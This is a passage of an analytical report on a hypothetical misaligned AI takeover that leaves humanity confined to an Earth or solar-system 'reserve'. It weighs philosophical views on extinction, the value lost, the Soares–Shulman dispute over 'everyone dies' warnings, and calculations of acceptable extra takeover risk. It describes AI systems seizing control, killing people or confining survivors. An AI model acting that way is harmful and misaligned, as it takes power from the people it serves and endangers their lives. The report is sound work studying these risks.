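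*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) describes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a lasting dystopia with little or no value. A strict reserve, where guards permanently limited people to the technology of 1800, would come close to a dystopia. A generous reserve fits these categories less easily, because life inside it could be good and most of what people had lost would be outside its borders.

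A reserve might also not be permanent. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing, and argues that its arrival would still be an existential catastrophe. She thinks such catastrophes should be defined by how much they lower the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. By that standard, a reserve would be a catastrophe even if the AI had a small chance of one day letting people out.

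Under Bostrom's wording, a misaligned AI would count as intelligent life from Earth, so such life would not have died out if the AI killed every human and carried on. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether the AI's future was "desirable". Greaves accepts that another species or an AI could replace humans without a catastrophe if it thought and felt as richly as humans do. Even an AI that felt nothing might create large numbers of beings whose lives went well.

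An AI that did this and also spared Earth might not have caused an existential catastrophe. That would take a good deal of luck if humanity would reject the AI's goals. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks it plausible that acausal trade would leave the universe looking much the same whether an AI or people controlled it, but adds that anyone worried about people alive today should still worry about what happens before things settle down.

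### How much a reserve would keep

A solar-system reserve would leave humanity one of the roughly 10²¹ stars that the fastest probes could reach, and an Earth reserve would leave it less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. If eight billion people divided the reachable stars equally, each would get about 125 billion, or half as many as the Milky Way contains, whereas on a solar-system reserve they would all share the Sun (calculated here).

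Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives if people ran minds on computers. An Earth reserve with eight billion people, each living 80 years, would hold about 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years. That is nearly a million times as many people as have ever been born.

The table shows how much of the future's value each reserve would keep, first if every life adds the same value, and then if value grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The figures, calculated for this report, are based on the assumption that the solar system's share of the lives would match its share of the stars.

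| Reserve | Share of reachable starlight | Lives | Value kept if every life counts equally | Value kept if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | about 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁴¹ | 29% |
| Solar system | about 10⁻²¹ | 10³⁷ | 10⁻²¹ | 64% |

The table shows that two people could agree on every fact about a reserve and still disagree about whether humanity had lost nearly everything, though few people would defend the logarithm as an exact measure of value. If every life counts equally, even a one-in-a-billion chance of winning back the whole universe would be worth about a trillion solar systems (calculated here), so the chance of escape would matter far more than the reserve.

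### Whether people would mind losing the universe

Soares says he is mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful. He told Christiano in a comment that whether and how people might survive "doesn't much matter relative to the issue of securing the cosmic endowment", meaning everything that a civilization from Earth could eventually reach and use.

Shulman objected that most people care a lot more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Soares agrees that many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, but guesses that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken.

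Nobody has tested that guess, and the best-known philosophical argument on the subject supports only part of it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would lose heart in what they were doing, such as looking for a cure for cancer. If he is right, people care about a future they won't see. But they want humanity to go on, and it could do that on a reserve without settling other galaxies.

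People might also mind losing their freedom more than losing galaxies or comfort. Many have risked their lives for their country's independence when they could have lived safely under foreign rule. Someone with those values could consider a reserve a disaster even if there were nothing worth having beyond the solar system.

### What makes extinction bad

Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who go through it. Jan Narveson argued that it would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children, even if humanity died out as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly concludes that extinction would not be wrong as long as nobody alive suffered against their will.

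On this view, a reserve differs from extinction only in how many people the takeover kills and how well the survivors live. A reserve that began peacefully would be far better than a massacre. But if an AI killed all but a few thousand people and kept the survivors in comfort, the result would be almost as bad as extinction.

Other philosophers think the absence of people would be a loss on top of the deaths. Derek Parfit made the classic argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone, and claimed that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. He reasoned that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, so civilization had barely begun.

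By Parfit's argument, an Earth reserve would have a great deal of value, because people could still have the billion years he had in mind. Later writers who accept his reasoning but also count the people who might live on computers around other stars consider a reserve almost as bad as extinction, since either would prevent almost all of those lives.

The further loss from extinction need not depend on numbers. Scheffler points out that singing, friendship, jokes and family celebrations would all end with humanity. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, said that extinction would kill the dead a second time, because nobody would remember them. Hans Jonas thought that people bring moral responsibility into a universe that might otherwise lack it. A reserve would preserve nearly all of these things, so people who share these concerns have the strongest reason to distinguish survival there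 from extinction.

People who want humanity to finish its science, or to become something more than human, would have less reason to be satisfied with a reserve, because an AI that feared rivals might forbid both.

A few philosophers think it would be better if there were no people. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but he opposes killing anyone to end humanity. He would presumably rather people lived on a reserve than were killed, and rather they chose to have no children there than survived for a billion years.

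### Wild animals on the reserve

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord saying that he doesn't mean his definition to exclude the value of other animals. Anyone who counts that value has to ask whether keeping Earth's wild places would be good for the animals living there.

Some people who care about animal suffering doubt that survival on a reserve would be a catastrophe. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is steady, on average about two of her offspring live long enough to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten very young. If they can suffer, an AI that preserved the oceans for a billion years would preserve an enormous amount of suffering. On this view, a sealed habitat without wild animals might be better than a reserve covering the whole Earth.

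The conclusion depends on whether very young fish feel anything, which nobody knows, and on how to weigh their pain against whatever is good in the lives of wild animals. Soares says people who decided to preserve nature might well change it to end this suffering, and he wouldn't consider humanity to have survived if an AI had altered it for similar reasons.

### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

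Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that AI would almost certainly kill us all, and many people understood Soares to be saying the same. Shulman objected to such warnings in the discussion of Soares's essay, two years before Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Shulman thinks the claim that people will almost certainly be killed is false. He argued that anyone who agreed with him but made the claim anyway would be using "deceptive rhetoric" to frighten people who care less about the cosmic endowment. He compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. He added that because Soares cares most about the cosmic endowment, and talk of death persuades people to do what Soares wants, Soares needed to check the claim as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient.

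Soares answered that he does expect people to die, and that he saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't pass through something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant confinement to the solar system, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. He also sees no need to mention exotic possibilities, such as aliens one day restoring people, noting that most people believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

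This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but it does less to justify the confidence of the warning, because Soares also said he had given these questions limited attention. The warning depends on his belief that an AI wouldn't care about people even slightly, and he offers only a few pointers on that in his essay. Greenblatt, who has tried to estimate the death toll from a takeover, writes in his notes for Redwood Research that he finds it implausible that one would almost certainly kill everyone.

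Another reader of Soares's essay had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected extinction. After learning otherwise, the reader asked what "P(doom)", the probability of disaster, was supposed to mean. Suppose someone thinks a takeover is 40 percent likely and accepts Greenblatt's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of extinction if one happens. Their P(doom) is 40 percent if doom means permanently losing control, but about 10 percent (0.40 × 0.25) if it means everyone dies. A public warning could include both numbers by adding one sentence.

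### Whether the disagreement should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, people should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of people on average or 90 percent, because in either case people would lose power and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Christiano agrees that the exact chance of billions of deaths has little effect on how much he cares about the risk. He finds 10, 50 and 90 percent all unacceptable, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilization.

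Greenblatt is almost exactly right about people who value the future in proportion to its size. Ord notes in his book that a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Someone who cared only about that loss should therefore refuse to bring advanced AI forward by a year if doing so raised the chance of a takeover by more than that fraction. This limit would be practically the same even if the AI left humanity a reserve.

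Whether people would survive a takeover can make a large difference to someone who mainly wants to stay alive. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose, generously, that an aligned AI would end almost all deaths as soon as it arrived. Having it arrive a year earlier would then spare the average person a 0.75 percent chance of dying. If a takeover would kill a share q of humanity, the most extra takeover risk this person should accept to gain that year is 0.75 percent divided by q.

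The last column of the table assumes that survivors on a reserve would lose half of what they value in life (calculated here).

| Share of people a takeover kills | Extra risk worth accepting if survivors lose nothing | Extra risk worth accepting if survivors lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

If going a year faster added two percentage points to the risk of takeover, this person should reject the speedup at a death toll of 90 percent and accept it at 25 percent, as long as life on the reserve was as good as life now. Greenblatt's two example figures can therefore lead to opposite decisions. If life on the reserve was worth only half as much, the person should reject the speedup at either death toll, which brings the answer closer to Greenblatt's.

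Age matters even more. A 90-year-old with a 15 percent chance of dying within the year could accept up to about 17 percent extra risk at the higher death toll and 60 percent at the lower one (calculated here). But a takeover would also endanger children, who have very little to gain from moving a year faster and no say in the decision.

The likely death toll also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures that couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run might still reduce deaths from failed attempts. Suppose a takeover is 10 percent likely and would kill half of humanity. By this report's calculation, lowering its probability to 9 percent would save 40 million lives on average, while lowering the death toll from 50 to 40 percent would save 80 million. Someone who cared only about the cosmic endowment would still choose to lower the probability, because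 saving lives after a takeover would do almost nothing to recover it.
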